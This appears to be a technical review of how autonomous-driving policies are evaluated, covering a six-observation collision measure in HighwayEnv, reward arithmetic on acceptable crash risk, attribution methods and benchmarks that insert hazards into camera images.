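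The ego vehicle is catching up with car C and could pass it only on the left, where car B is even closer. Cars in HighwayEnv are five metres long, which leaves 12.2 metres between the ego vehicle's front and car B's rear. At a closing speed of 7.3 m/s, they touch after about 1.7 seconds. One timestep lasts a second by default, according to the Farama Foundation's *Highway*, so this estimate is consistent with a crash two timesteps later.

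Now take an invented policy with the following probabilities:

| Action | First case | Second case | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEFT | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| RIGHT | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| FASTER | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

Its score is m_c = (0.20 + 0.50 + 0.10) / 3 = 0.27. A policy that chose among the five actions at random would score 0.20, so 0.27 is above chance even though it might look low.

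### Why the observations stay fixed

A program recomputes m_c after a training update by passing six observations through the network and averaging six numbers. Measuring a collision rate takes far more work. According to *HighJax*, the simulator's documentation, a training run like the published one uses 128 episodes of 400 timesteps for each update, or 51,200 timesteps. If 15% of 128 episodes ended in a crash, the 95% margin of error on that rate would still be about six percentage points either way, whereas m_c has no such margin.

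Keeping the observations fixed also makes the measure differentiable. Each action probability varies smoothly with the network's weights θ, so the gradient ∇m_c gives the change in weights that would raise the measure fastest. A crash count has no such simple gradient, because changing the weights also changes which situations the vehicle gets into, and each run either contains a crash or doesn't.

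The choice of observations still introduces chance. If the six cases were a random sample of pre-crash states, the invented policy's score of 0.27 would have a rough 95% interval from 0.11 to 0.43. With 100 cases for each action and the same spread, the margin would shrink to about 0.014 either way.

### The training run

Rachum and colleagues deliberately slowed the training so that they could follow the changes. The agent's survival score rose from 0.04 to 0.37 in the first million timesteps, as the agent learned to drive slowly in the rightmost lane, and reached 0.85 by four million. The agent started to speed up and crash more often only after that.

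Written as a formula, its reward at each timestep is:

r = −1·[collision] + 0.4·ṽ + 0.1·ℓ̃

The bracket is 1 if the ego vehicle collides and 0 if it doesn't. The speed term ṽ rises from 0 at 20 m/s to 1 at 30 m/s, and the lane term ℓ̃ rises from 0 in the leftmost lane to 1 in the rightmost. A collision ends the episode, so the agent also loses all the reward it would have earned afterwards.

How much crash risk does this reward make worth accepting? Compare two ways of driving in the rightmost lane. At 20 m/s the agent earns 0.1 per timestep, and at 30 m/s it earns 0.5. Suppose that the slow drive never ends in a crash, while the fast one has a crash probability p at each timestep. Let γ be the discount factor, by which the agent multiplies rewards for each timestep of delay, and suppose that the episode has no time limit. The two total rewards are:

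V(slow) = 0.1 / (1 − γ)

V(fast) = 0.5 − p + γ·(1 − p)·V(fast)

Setting them equal gives:

p = 0.4 / (1 + γ·V(slow))

The numerator is the reward the agent gains per timestep by driving fast. The denominator is the loss from a crash, which is the penalty of 1 plus the future reward lost. If γ is 0.99, a common choice, then V(slow) is 10, the loss from a crash is 10.9 and p is 3.7%. The reward therefore favours the faster speed even if it causes a crash about every 27 seconds, or every 820 metres.

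The agent probably had even less incentive to drive carefully. *HighJax* sets γ to 0.95 by default, and its command for reproducing the published run doesn't change it. With this value, the agent gives less weight to the future, so a crash lowers its discounted return by only 2.9 and the break-even risk rises to 13.8% per timestep.

Scaling the reward also changes the result. HighwayEnv by default rescales the reward to lie between 0 and 1, which here means using (r + 1) / 1.5. This looks harmless, but it pays the agent for every timestep in which the episode continues, so a crash costs more:

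| Reward used in training | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| As in the formula above | 3.7% | 13.8% |
| Rescaled | 0.36% | 1.8% |

Rachum and colleagues mention the rescaled reward only for benchmarking, so the upper row is more likely to apply.

These figures help explain why the agent sped up. A survival score of 0.85 over 400 timesteps implies a crash risk below 0.1% per timestep, whether the score means the share of episodes completed or the average share of an episode survived. The agent could therefore take on many times more risk before driving faster stopped increasing its return, at least under the unscaled reward. As with the indifference point of Knox and colleagues, designers can find this fault by examining the reward before they train a policy on it.

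### Tracing the measure to training data

Rachum and colleagues propose three existing methods for explaining why m_c is high, but do not run any of them. One is training-data attribution, which looks for the recorded experiences that pushed a policy towards a behaviour. They adapt a version that Hu and colleagues published in 2025. For each experience z in the current batch, the influence is the product of two gradients:

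I(z) = ∇m_c(π) · ∇L(z)

L(z) is that experience's contribution to the training objective, which the algorithm tries to raise. Suppose there are only two weights, ∇m_c is (0.2, −0.1) and ∇L(z) is (0.5, 0.3). The influence is 0.2 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.07, which is positive, so learning from z raises m_c slightly. An evaluator could add up the influences for each update to see when the behaviour emerged, then look for what the most influential experiences have in common. For the highway agent, they might be fast drives that happened to end well.

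The method covers only the current update, so the influence score leaves out how an experience that makes the agent drive faster also changes what it will encounter later. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) makes the general point that two counterfactual questions have the same answer when the data are fixed but different answers when a learner shapes its own future data. The gradient formula also assumes a simpler training algorithm than most reinforcement learning programs use.

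A high influence score may also have little to do with the behaviour. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, planted a behaviour with a known cause in a small language model and tested whether attribution methods could find it. Ranking training steps by gradient size alone, which ignores the behaviour, did 4.2 to 4.5 times better than chance and matched or beat the best targeted method in two of three training runs. Driving policies may differ, but an attribution of m_c would need to be compared with a gradient-size ranking before anyone relied on it.

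In *D'BEAST*, Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026) did run an attribution for a much simpler driving agent. It chooses from nine combinations of steering and pedals every 0.2 seconds on a 232-metre loop in CARLA. The agent uses a table of values instead of a neural network, so they could replay the whole training log with some experiences removed and get the exact resulting table. They examined 47 decisions that an altered version of the agent made shortly before failing, and where the full agent would have chosen differently. In 46 of them, changing a small group of bad experiences (median size one) made the full agent choose the failing action too.

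In one case, the agent braked and steered left at a junction. It would have driven straight on without one earlier episode in which it had done so and left the road. When the researchers kept that episode but removed its penalty, the agent still braked and steered left, but by a much smaller margin. The agent had therefore learned partly from the episode ending when it left the road.

These results show that a decision can be traced to a cause, but many of the agent's choices were near ties, so they were easy to change. Removing ordinary experiences of the failing action also changed the decision in 6 of the 26 cases where such experiences existed. Exact replay works only with a table, so an evaluator would have to use estimates such as the gradient product for the highway agent's network.

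### Dividing the measure among the inputs

Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide a total fairly among the factors that produced it. Here the total is m_c and the factors are the policy's inputs, the numbers in the observation. The method compares m_c with and without each input, for every combination of the other inputs, and averages the differences. To remove an input, it averages the policy's action probabilities over the values that input could plausibly have had.

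Suppose that a policy has only two inputs, the distance to the car ahead and its relative speed, and that m_c comes out as follows:

| Inputs available | m_c |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.20 |
| Distance only | 0.35 |
| Speed only | 0.25 |
| Both | 0.60 |

Adding distance raises the measure by 0.15 when speed is missing and by 0.35 when it is present, so the Shapley value of distance is the average, 0.25. The value for speed is 0.15, the average of 0.05 and 0.25. The two values add up to the full rise of 0.40. This result would suggest first examining how the policy responds to distance.

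The number of combinations doubles with every input, reaching about 34 million with 25 inputs. Rachum and colleagues put the practical limit for exact calculation at around 20 inputs. In the six collision cases, the five presence values and the ego vehicle's x never vary, and leaving them out reduces the number of inputs to 19. Treating each row as one input would leave 32 combinations, and knowing which car the policy responded to may be enough. The paper that introduced the original method reports tests only on small problems without neural networks, so it isn't clear how well either version would work here.

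### The smallest change that would lower the measure

The third method looks for a new policy that has a chosen value of m_c, written m*, and otherwise stays as close as possible to the old policy π₀. It minimises:

|m_c(π) − m*| + k · D(π₀ ‖ π)

D is the same divergence that Cornelisse and colleagues used to keep their policy close to human driving, and k sets how much closeness matters. The evaluator then compares the two policies to see where the action probabilities changed. Rachum and colleagues imagine a result in which lowering m_c from 0.7 to 0.1 requires only that the policy choose SLOWER instead of FASTER when a car is close ahead. The original method needed new test runs at every step to estimate the reward. With m_c in place of the reward, the method can compute the target term without new runs.

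Because m_c covers only six observations, a large network might lower it by changing its output for those six and very similar ones, while driving as before everywhere else. The change to the policy would be small, but it would be an uninformative explanation. An evaluator could detect this by checking whether the new policy also behaves differently before crashes not used in the measure.

### Decoding the six cases

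Rachum and colleagues say they cherry-picked the cases and call m_c a proof of concept. They plot it over the course of training but do not test how closely it follows the crash rate, so it is worth checking whether m_c measures a tendency to crash before trying to explain it.

The published observations allow a partial check. For each action, the table below gives the nearest car ahead in the lane the action leads to, and the distance between the centres of the two cars. The last column gives the time until contact if the action takes effect at once and the other car keeps its speed.

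| Case | Ego vehicle | Nearest car ahead | Time to contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEFT, epoch 148 | Rightmost lane, 29.8 m/s | 17.2 m, 7.3 m/s slower | 1.7 s |
| LEFT, epoch 221 | Rightmost lane, 30.0 m/s | 14.4 m, 8.2 m/s slower | 1.2 s |
| RIGHT, epoch 92 | Leftmost lane, 24.9 m/s | 65.2 m, 3.8 m/s slower | 15.7 s |
| RIGHT, epoch 111 | Leftmost lane, 25.8 m/s | 36.4 m, 4.4 m/s slower | 7.1 s |
| FASTER, epoch 81 | Rightmost lane, 20.7 m/s | 13.2 m, 0.4 m/s faster | 2.1 s |
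| FASTER, epoch 117 | Rightmost lane, 25.7 m/s | 17.6 m, 5.3 m/s slower | 1.3 s |

The LEFT and FASTER cases look dangerous, but the two RIGHT cases do not, because the next lane is clear for more than 30 metres. The agent probably chose RIGHT twice. Two lanes over, a car is 12.6 metres ahead in one case and 10.6 metres ahead in the other, each about 5 m/s slower, and a second lane change would run into it. Another car might instead have moved into the ego vehicle's path, since the simulated traffic also changes lanes.

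If the second RIGHT caused the crash, m_c includes a harmless action. A policy that moves one lane to the right and stays there would drive safely but still score high on the RIGHT term. In the invented example above, the RIGHT term makes up over 60% of the total score.

The last FASTER case has the opposite problem. At its present speed, the ego vehicle would reach the car ahead in 2.4 seconds. Suppose a policy gives IDLE a probability of 0.8 there, and FASTER and SLOWER 0.1 each. The measure is 0.1 for this case, although the policy will probably not brake and will crash one second later than the original agent did.

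### Choosing the lead time

The lead time is the interval between the observation and the crash. If it is too short, the collision may already be unavoidable, and the policy's action probabilities no longer matter. If it is too long, the action may be unrelated to the crash.

Rachum and colleagues used two timesteps for all six cases and do not report whether another action would have avoided the crash, but the observations suggest that it would have. In five cases, IDLE would have kept the ego vehicle clear of every listed car for at least 3.5 seconds. In the last FASTER case, SLOWER would have lowered the target speed to 20 m/s, just below the speed of the car ahead. This arithmetic assumes that the other cars stay in their lanes and that the ego vehicle changes speed quickly, so rerunning the simulator would be a better test.

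Irfan and colleagues ran such a test in CARLA by letting a failing policy drive up to the decision in question and then handing control to the fully trained agent. The agent reached the goal in three of nine valid cases. In the other six, the decision came one to four steps before the car left the road, too late for the agent to recover. A step there lasts 0.2 seconds, so four steps are less than one timestep in HighwayEnv. Lead times should therefore be reported in seconds.

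No single lead time suits every crash. In the two RIGHT cases, an observation one timestep before the crash would probably have captured the harmful second lane change. A measure could also combine both decisions. If o₁ is the observation before the first RIGHT and o₂ the one after it, the probability of the full sequence is:

π(RIGHT | o₁) · π(RIGHT | o₂)

A policy that gives the first lane change a probability of 0.6 and the second 0.05 would score 0.03, the product of the two, which is a much better measure of its danger than 0.6. The product is still differentiable and can still be computed without new runs.

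A more systematic approach is to look for the last moment when the crash was avoidable. *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (2022) does something similar. Its search program tries actions in the simulator, backing up at each dead end, until it finds a route that completes the task. The paper calls a state on that route a boundary state if a wrong action there leads to a dead end. Testers can then bring an agent to these states and observe what it does. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) points out that the search has to find a complete route first, and that one route may not pass every kind of danger.

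### What selecting by outcome leaves out

BXRL deliberately leaves consequences out of its definition. However, the six observations are in m_c only because a crash followed them, and selecting observations this way distorts the result.

Measuring a policy in the states just before its own crashes favours states in which it was especially likely to take the action that led to the crash. Suppose that a policy meets two kinds of dangerous gap equally often, and moves into the first kind with probability 0.1 and the second with probability 0.5. Its average probability is 0.3. If every such move causes a crash, five in six crashes come from the second kind, so the average over the pre-crash states is 0.43. The measure therefore overstates how often this policy moves into dangerous gaps. A new policy with different weaknesses would not have the same upward bias in those states, so comparing the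 two would be unfair to the old one.

Selecting only crashes also leaves out the similar states in which the same action was safe. If an agent accelerates towards a car ahead 1,000 times and crashes 20 times, the 20 crashes alone don't show what separated them from the other 980 cases. The gap may have been shorter, or the car ahead may have happened to brake. A policy that never accelerated and one that accelerated only when it was safe would both score perfectly on m_c.

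### States that other policies never reach

A policy's crash rate also depends on how often it gets into dangerous states. For an action a taken in state o, the contribution to crashes per timestep is:

d(o) · π(a | o) · P(crash | o, a)

Here d(o) is the share of timesteps that the policy spends in that state. The collision measure contains only the middle factor. Suppose that policy A reaches a dangerous state once in 10,000 timesteps and takes the wrong action half the time, while policy B reaches it once in 1,000 timesteps and takes the wrong action 10% of the time. If the wrong action always leads to a crash, B crashes twice as often as A, even though B's score is one fifth of A's.

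When d(o) is zero, the score may be meaningless. Training doesn't correct what a network does in situations that the agent never encounters, so its action probabilities there can be arbitrary. The six cases come from epochs 81 to 221. At 51,200 timesteps per epoch, that is after the first four million timesteps, when the agent had begun to speed up. Earlier versions of the agent, which drove slowly in the rightmost lane, may seldom have been in the leftmost lane or at 30 m/s with a slower car just ahead. Part of the curve of m_c over training may therefore describe responses to situations that the agent wasn't encountering at the time.

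*Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (Li, Bi and Ding, 2026) calls such gaps in the data audit blind spots. In a test on a small grid maze, Li, Bi and Ding estimated one policy's total reward from the logs of another that seldom visited the same squares. The true value was 3.0. With 100 logged runs, the mean squared error was 8.8, and with 500 it was still 5.7. With the original 100 plus five runs designed to visit the missing squares, it fell to 0.085. More crashes from the same highway agent would similarly do little to improve m_c for a policy that drives differently.

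A few fixed states can be enough if they are chosen for the right purpose. *Policy Evaluation Networks* (2020) feeds a policy a set of probing states and trains a second network to predict the policy's total reward from its responses. Training also adjusts the probing states to make them more informative. *General Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2022) developed the idea further on simulated robots. For a hopping robot, copying a good policy's actions in only five probing states produced a new policy with a total reward of 2,200, compared with 2,450 for the original. The number of states in m_c is therefore not a fatal weakness in itself, but no training or test links those states to crashes.

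### The remedies that BXRL proposes

Rachum and colleagues discuss three difficulties in choosing observations, using overtaking as their example, and suggest a remedy for each without testing it.

Two policies may do the same thing at different moments. If one starts overtaking 20 metres behind the car ahead and the other at 10 metres, a measure based on the 20-metre observation would miss the second policy's overtaking. The suggested remedy is to group observations that are equivalent for the behaviour, using a learned representation that places them close together. This would also help m_c, because a policy should respond in much the same way to a gap of 14 metres as to one of 16.

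For states that some policies never visit, one suggestion is to weight each observation by the ratio of how often the policy reaches it to how often it appears in the data. This ratio can be estimated from recorded data. With only six observations, though, it could be close to zero for all of them, and weighting cannot supply the missing states. Other methods give guaranteed bounds on a measure under worst-case changes, but the bounds would probably be very wide for so few cases.

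Overtaking remains difficult to measure because it takes several actions at different times. They propose breaking it into parts, measuring each part and combining the results using logical rules about the order of the parts. The two RIGHT cases show that collisions also need to be measured this way.

### Building a sounder version

An evaluator could fix most of these weaknesses with a larger set of crashes and some extra simulation at the start. HighJax suits this because it passes the complete simulation state into every step, so an evaluator can continue from a saved state as often as necessary, with a different action each time.

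1. Collect crashes from many policies, including several training runs and the kinds of policy to be compared. Draw cases at random within each type of crash, and set aside a third of the crashes before looking at any of them. Whole training runs should go into one part or the other, since crashes from the same run tend to be alike.

2. Save the observation and the full simulator state at several lead times, for example one, two, three and five seconds before contact. From each state, try every action and let a careful reference policy drive on. Discard the states from which every attempt ends in a crash.

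3. Add control states in which the same action was safe. They should match the pre-crash states in lane, speed and distance to the nearest cars, so that a policy cannot score well merely by avoiding the action altogether.

4. Estimate the crash risk of every action in every state. If q(o, a) is the share of continuations that end in a crash after action a, the measure for N states becomes:

m(π) = (1/N) · Σ π(a | o) · q(o, a)

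The sum runs over all states and all five actions. In the last FASTER case, suppose q is 0.98 for FASTER, 0.70 for IDLE and 0.02 for SLOWER. The policy that mostly chose IDLE now scores 0.1 × 0.98 + 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.66 instead of 0.1. The values of q stay fixed once the evaluator has estimated them, so the measure still takes little compute and remains differentiable. These values depend on the reference policy, so the evaluator should use the same reference policy for every policy under test.

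5. For each policy under test, check how many of the states resemble ones that it reaches in its own driving. If few do, its score should carry a warning or be left out.

6. Compute the measure on the crashes set aside in the first step, together with matching control states. A policy that scores well only on the cases used to build the measure may have been tuned to them.

7. Compare the measure with the crash rates of policies that played no part in building it. The evaluator needs perhaps 30 policies from separate training runs, because successive versions from one run are too similar to count as independent evidence. If the measure ranks them in nearly the same order as their crash rates, it can stand in for long test runs when someone wants a quick comparison. If it doesn't, it can still be used to study one particular mistake, but it should not be called a measure of how likely a policy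 is to crash.

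## Testing reactions to a hazard placed in the vehicle's path

Rachum and colleagues based their collision measure on six observations from crashes that one agent happened to have, with no matching safe states for comparison. An experimenter can create matched hazardous and safe states by taking a recording of ordinary driving and editing an obstacle into the camera images, at a point the vehicle later drove through. The policy then plans a path from each version. The two versions differ only in the obstacle, so any difference between the plans is a response to it.

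### Placing the object

ReactBench-AD, by Theodoridis and colleagues, tests how driving agents react to sudden hazards. It uses 3,228 scenes from NAVSIM's test data (ReactNAV) and 1,045 from NVIDIA's PhysicalAI-Autonomous-Vehicles dataset (ReactPAI). In these scenes, the recorded vehicle is travelling at between 5 and 40 km/h. The researchers insert one of three objects: a pedestrian crossing the road, a pedestrian standing in it, or a stationary car.

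Each edited scene has the object where the vehicle's front bumper was τ seconds later in the recording, with τ set to 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 or 2.0. The crossing pedestrian walks at 1.4 m/s and reaches that point at the same moment as the bumper. A vehicle that drove on as recorded would therefore hit the object within τ seconds. With three objects and four times, each scene has twelve edited versions.

A program renders a 3D model of the object into the camera views and earlier frames that the policy receives. It hides any part of the object that something nearer would block, and it changes only the pixels of the object and its shadow. An independent object detector found the object in 99.3% of the edited front-camera images.

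### Scoring both plans in the edited scene

The main measure is the edit effect. For any score M, it is:

ΔM = M(plan made with the object in view; edited scene) − M(plan made without it; edited scene)

The second term scores a plan against an object that was absent from the policy's input, which shows what would have happened if the policy had not reacted to the hazard. If that plan were scored in the original scene instead, the difference between the terms would mostly reflect how dangerous the object is, because nearly all plans are safe in the original scene and nearly all collide in the edited one.

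Using the edited scene for both plans also avoids crediting a policy for missing the hazard by luck. One policy, Alpamayo 2, avoided a standing pedestrian in 52.0% of ReactNAV scenes at τ = 2 seconds. Its plans for the unedited images would have missed the same spot in 43.4% of scenes, so only 8.6 percentage points came from seeing the pedestrian. Many of the other plans missed the pedestrian only because they left the road or hit something else.

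A plan on ReactNAV counts as safe only if it stays on the drivable surface and has no at-fault collision under a slightly stricter version of NAVSIM's rule. ReactPAI has no map, so only collisions count there. Both plans for a scene use the same random seed, which keeps chance differences out of the comparison.

Two further measures describe responses that do not prevent the crash. One is the change in contact speed, averaged over scenes in which both plans collide. The other is the share of plans left essentially unchanged, meaning that their waypoints moved by less than a set distance on average. An invented case shows why all three are useful. The ego vehicle is travelling at 20 km/h, a pedestrian is standing 11.1 metres ahead, and the policy plans two waypoints a second for four seconds:

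| Response to the pedestrian | Collision | Contact speed | Average shift of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 20 km/h | 0 m |
| Brakes at 1 m/s² | Yes | 11 km/h | 3.2 m |
| Brakes at 2 m/s² | No | – | 6.1 m |

A collision count treats the first two responses as equal, although the second halves the speed of the impact.

When a policy learns to avoid its mildest collisions, those collisions drop out of the average contact speed. The change in contact speed can then shrink even though the policy is improving, so readers should consider it together with the share of safe plans.

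### What braking could have prevented

The earlier braking calculation put the limit for a stop at about 29 km/h when τ is 0.5 seconds and the vehicle brakes at 8 m/s². Above that speed, braking still softens the impact. A vehicle that starts at speed v and brakes at a rate a from the first instant reaches the object at:

v(contact) = √(v² − 2a·vτ)

From 40 km/h, the vehicle has 5.6 metres and hits the object at about 21 km/h. The braking needed for a stop is v / (2τ), so the longer times are much easier:

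| τ | Braking needed from 20 km/h | Braking needed from 40 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 5.6 m/s² | 11.1 m/s² (not possible) |
| 1.0 s | 2.8 m/s² | 5.6 m/s² |
| 1.5 s | 1.9 m/s² | 3.7 m/s² |
| 2.0 s | 1.4 m/s² | 2.8 m/s² |

At two seconds, even the fastest vehicle in the test needs only firm braking, and most need much less, so a collision is weak evidence about the limits of the brakes.

The calculation assumes no reaction time. With the typical human delay of 1.5 seconds that Liu and colleagues use, a driver at 40 km/h who noticed the object two seconds away would have half a second left, and would also hit it at about 21 km/h. The comparison is less harsh on policies that receive earlier frames, because those frames already show the object. On ReactNAV, the earlier frames go back 1.5 seconds.

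### Results for six policies

Theodoridis and colleagues tested four vision-language-action models, which build a driving policy on a network trained on images and text: AutoVLA, ReCogDrive, and NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 and Alpamayo 2. They also tested two world-action models, DriveWAM and SimWAM, which build on a video generator. The table gives the edit effect at τ = 2 seconds, in percentage points of safe plans, and the change in contact speed for the standing pedestrian.

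| Policy and scenes | Crossing pedestrian | Standing pedestrian | Stationary car | Contact speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5, ReactPAI | +35.1 | +35.7 | +25.6 | −8.8 km/h |
| Alpamayo 2, ReactPAI | +34.1 | +15.9 | +25.2 | −5.9 km/h |
| Alpamayo 1.5, ReactNAV | +8.7 | +17.6 | +28.8 | −4.8 km/h |
| Alpamayo 2, ReactNAV | +8.4 | +12.3 | +22.4 | −2.5 km/h |
| AutoVLA, ReactNAV | +0.9 | +1.0 | +3.3 | −0.2 km/h |
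| ReCogDrive, ReactNAV | +0.4 | +0.4 | +1.9 | −1.2 km/h |
| DriveWAM, ReactNAV | +0.1 | +2.1 | +5.6 | −0.9 km/h |
| SimWAM, ReactNAV | +0.2 | +0.7 | +2.3 | −1.3 km/h |

Alpamayo 1.5 had the best result in the test, with a standing pedestrian on ReactPAI, but 62% of its plans were still unsafe. No policy gained even one percentage point at half a second, and excluding the unavoidable cases barely changed this.

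The Alpamayo models were trained mainly on NVIDIA's own recordings. On ReactNAV they receive input from fewer cameras than they were designed for, and the frames are half a second apart instead of a tenth of a second, so ReactPAI is the fairer test of them. The other four policies were trained on NAVSIM data, so unfamiliar cameras cannot explain their results.

With a crossing pedestrian in view, 34.9% of AutoVLA's plans shifted by less than five centimetres on average. This share depends on which side cameras the model uses, and these differ between AutoVLA's published description and its released code. With the cameras in the description, the share rose to 61.4%.

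Reactions did not improve as benchmark scores rose. ReCogDrive's developers released a version from each of its three training stages, and its NAVSIM score rose from 84.1 to 86.5 and then 90.8. At driving speeds below 20 km/h, the edit effect for stationary cars fell from 10.4 points to 4.9 and then 3.3 over the same stages. The first two versions also differ in the part of the network that produces the path, so training may not explain all of the first drop. SimWAM showed the same pattern between its two stages.

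### Real obstacles instead of edited ones

A policy might ignore an inserted pedestrian because the edited image looks unnatural. To test this, Theodoridis and colleagues found 308 unedited scenes with a nearly stationary vehicle 5 to 15 metres ahead. They changed only the speed and past motion reported to the policy, so that the ego vehicle appeared to be heading for a collision. They used the three policies that receive a single frame, since earlier frames would have contradicted the false speed.

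None of the three produced a safe plan when the collision was a second or less away. At 1.5 seconds, at most 1% of plans were safe, although braking at 3 m/s² would always have prevented the collision. At 2 seconds, where half of the speeds were 12 km/h or lower, 23% to 29% of plans were safe. Poor editing therefore cannot be the main reason for their failures. The Alpamayo models and AutoVLA had no such check.

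### Hazards in the written reasoning

The two Alpamayo models write a short text about the situation before they plan a path, which helps show where the failure occurs. For most ReactPAI scenes with an inserted pedestrian, the text changed to an instruction to slow down or stop and mentioned the pedestrian. Most of the plans that followed still did not slow the vehicle enough.

The difference between recognizing a hazard and acting on it was particularly clear with the standing pedestrian. Alpamayo 1.5's text described someone standing in the lane in 60% of cases, and Alpamayo 2's did so in 56%. But in the last half second of the plan, Alpamayo 1.5 was 13.0 km/h slower than without the pedestrian, while Alpamayo 2 was only 7.7 km/h slower. When a car was inserted instead, the text described it as stationary in only 33% of cases for Alpamayo 1.5 and 24% for Alpamayo 2. Alpamayo 1.5 most often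 switched to an instruction to keep its distance, as if the car were moving.

The researchers then replaced the reasoning text with a fixed order to stop immediately. For Alpamayo 1.5, this raised the share of plans without a collision by 7 to 15 percentage points, depending on the object, but more than half still collided. For Alpamayo 2, no fixed text changed the share by more than 2.6 points. Hiding the text from the path planner moved Alpamayo 1.5's plans by 0.89 metres on average and Alpamayo 2's by 0.55 metres. The text influences the path but is a poor predictor of what the vehicle will do, so an evaluator who graded the reasoning would have passed many plans that drive into a pedestrian.

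### Teaching a policy to brake

If a policy recognises hazards but has seldom seen hard braking in its training data, a little extra training might teach it to brake hard. Theodoridis and colleagues tried this with the imitation-trained version of ReCogDrive.

Reinforcement learning was unpromising because it can only strengthen actions that the policy already tries. The researchers sampled 32 candidate plans for each of 300 hazardous scenes, and the usual reward would have reinforced a safe plan in only 1.3% of the scenes.

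The researchers instead wrote the correct plans themselves. In each target plan, the vehicle follows the recorded path but brakes at a constant rate of up to 8 m/s² to stop one metre before the object. The training set had 11,742 of these hazardous samples and as many harmless ones, in which the same objects stood or moved well to the side and the target was the recorded drive. The harmless samples kept the policy from learning to brake for every edited image. An equal number of unedited scenes preserved its ordinary driving. Training changed only the part of the network that produces the path and took 276 update steps.

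| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Edit effect on ReactNAV, all objects and times | +0.5 points | +41.4 points |
| Edit effect with standing animals, absent from training | +0.1 points | +28.1 points |
| Safe plans before real stationary vehicles | 6.8% | 54.2% |
| Ordinary NAVSIM score | 86.2 | 86.0 |

The first row overstates what the policy learned, since the training hazards used the same objects, placements and rendering as the test hazards. The results with real vehicles are better evidence. Retraining did little harm in the unedited scenes, where the policy planned a drive at least 20% shorter in only 0.9% of cases. The image-processing part stayed fixed during retraining, so the network probably already represented whether the road ahead was blocked but had not learned to respond.

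### Taking a real pedestrian out

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, erased pedestrians from real scenes instead of adding hazards. This makes the hazard real and its position natural. But recorded pedestrians seldom require a reaction, because the human driver has usually already responded to them. The vehicle was stationary in most of the 246 NAVSIM scenes. To create a need to react, they also ran the policies with the vehicle's reported speed set to 4 and 8 m/s.

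Six policies produced 787 plans that would have come within a metre of the erased pedestrian. A response counted as avoidance if seeing the pedestrian moved the plan by at least half a metre and increased the clearance by at least half a metre. Only 15 plans, or 1.9%, qualified.

They included a control that ReactBench-AD lacks. They darkened and tinted each image to resemble night, which should not change the correct plan. On nuScenes frames, removing the pedestrian moved the plans only 0.23 to 0.47 times as far as this change in lighting did. A shift in the plan is therefore weak evidence of a reaction unless it goes in the right direction. The plans of SimLingo, a policy trained in simulation, moved towards the pedestrian in 32 scenes and away in 13.

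The collision rates of DiffusionDrive and SimLingo show that a model can have a low collision count without reacting to the pedestrian. At 8 m/s on nuScenes, DiffusionDrive hit the pedestrian's recorded path in 7.6% of cases with the pedestrian visible and 9.2% with the pedestrian erased. SimLingo's rates were 40.5% and 36.6%. DiffusionDrive probably collided less often because it planned to drive half as far as the human driver, while SimLingo planned to drive more than twice as far.

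Alpamayo 1.5 was in both studies and did much worse in Yang and colleagues' test, where its hazard response was near zero. They matched the nuScenes cameras only approximately to the views the model takes as input, and looked only 2.5 seconds ahead. The changed speeds may also have conflicted with earlier frames from a stationary car. The ReactPAI result is probably more reliable for this policy.

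*ExceptionDrive* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) inserted a wider range of hazards into nuScenes scenes, including collapsed road surfaces and conflicts at signals. An image-editing model added the hazards by following written instructions, and a second model estimated where each one lay on the ground. The benchmark has 3,181 pairs of original and edited scenes. Seven planners entered the marked danger area in 78% to 92% of cases.

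These rates come only from the edited scenes, so they do not distinguish a planner that ignored the hazard from one that responded too weakly. Luo and colleagues also report how far each plan shifted, regardless of whether the shift helped. AutoVLA's plans shifted by almost two metres on average but still entered the danger area in 82% of cases. Part of that shift may come from incidental changes to the image, since lighting alone strongly affected plans in the study by Yang and colleagues.

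### Hazards in closed-loop tests

All three editing studies score a single plan, but on the road a policy replans several times a second, so later plans could improve on a weak first response. The results at different values of τ give indirect evidence of whether they would. DriveWAM, for example, gained 2.1 points with a standing pedestrian two seconds away, 0.6 at 1.5 seconds and 0.1 at one second, so replanning would probably not have made its response adequate. The evidence is indirect because each of those scenes starts at full speed, whereas a vehicle that had begun to brake would arrive more slowly.

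*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) is a closed-loop test, in which the vehicle actually drives. It uses 100 pairs of short routes in CARLA. Both routes in a pair have the same road, traffic and goal. One contains a standard CARLA situation, and the other makes a single change to it, such as replacing a pedestrian with an animal. There are 17 kinds of change. Fail2Drive therefore compares a familiar hazard with an unfamiliar one, whereas ReactBench-AD compares a hazard with no hazard. Some pairs instead add something harmless, such as a traffic cone in the next lane, and the vehicle should keep driving.

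*BLUE* (2026), a later paper that uses the benchmark, gives the formula for the relative change in a score as 100 · (changed − standard) / standard. The last column below adds the plain difference:

| Model | Success, standard routes | Success, changed routes | Relative change | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 39.1% | 31.4% | −19.7% | 7.7 |
| HiP-AD | 70.7% | 56.7% | −19.8% | 14.0 |
| TransFuser++ | 78.5% | 61.1% | −22.2% | 17.4 |
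| SimLingo | 79.3% | 55.0% | −30.6% | 24.3 |
| PlanT 2.0 | 85.0% | 58.0% | −31.8% | 27.0 |
| PDMLite-F2D (hand-written rules) | 97.0% | 95.3% | −1.8% | 1.7 |

Gerstenecker and colleagues tested seven learned models and found an average relative drop of 22.8%. The rule-based driver's results show that nearly all the changed routes are solvable. PlanT 2.0 receives the true positions of all objects from the simulator, so poor vision cannot explain its drop.

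On one set of routes, a wall blocks the road, usually with a picture of a road printed on it. The scores of the four strongest learned models fell from near-perfect to zero. TransFuser++ also hit the wall, even though it has a laser scanner, which can detect a wall whatever is printed on it. The researchers do not claim that these results carry over directly to real roads, since CARLA's images are synthetic.

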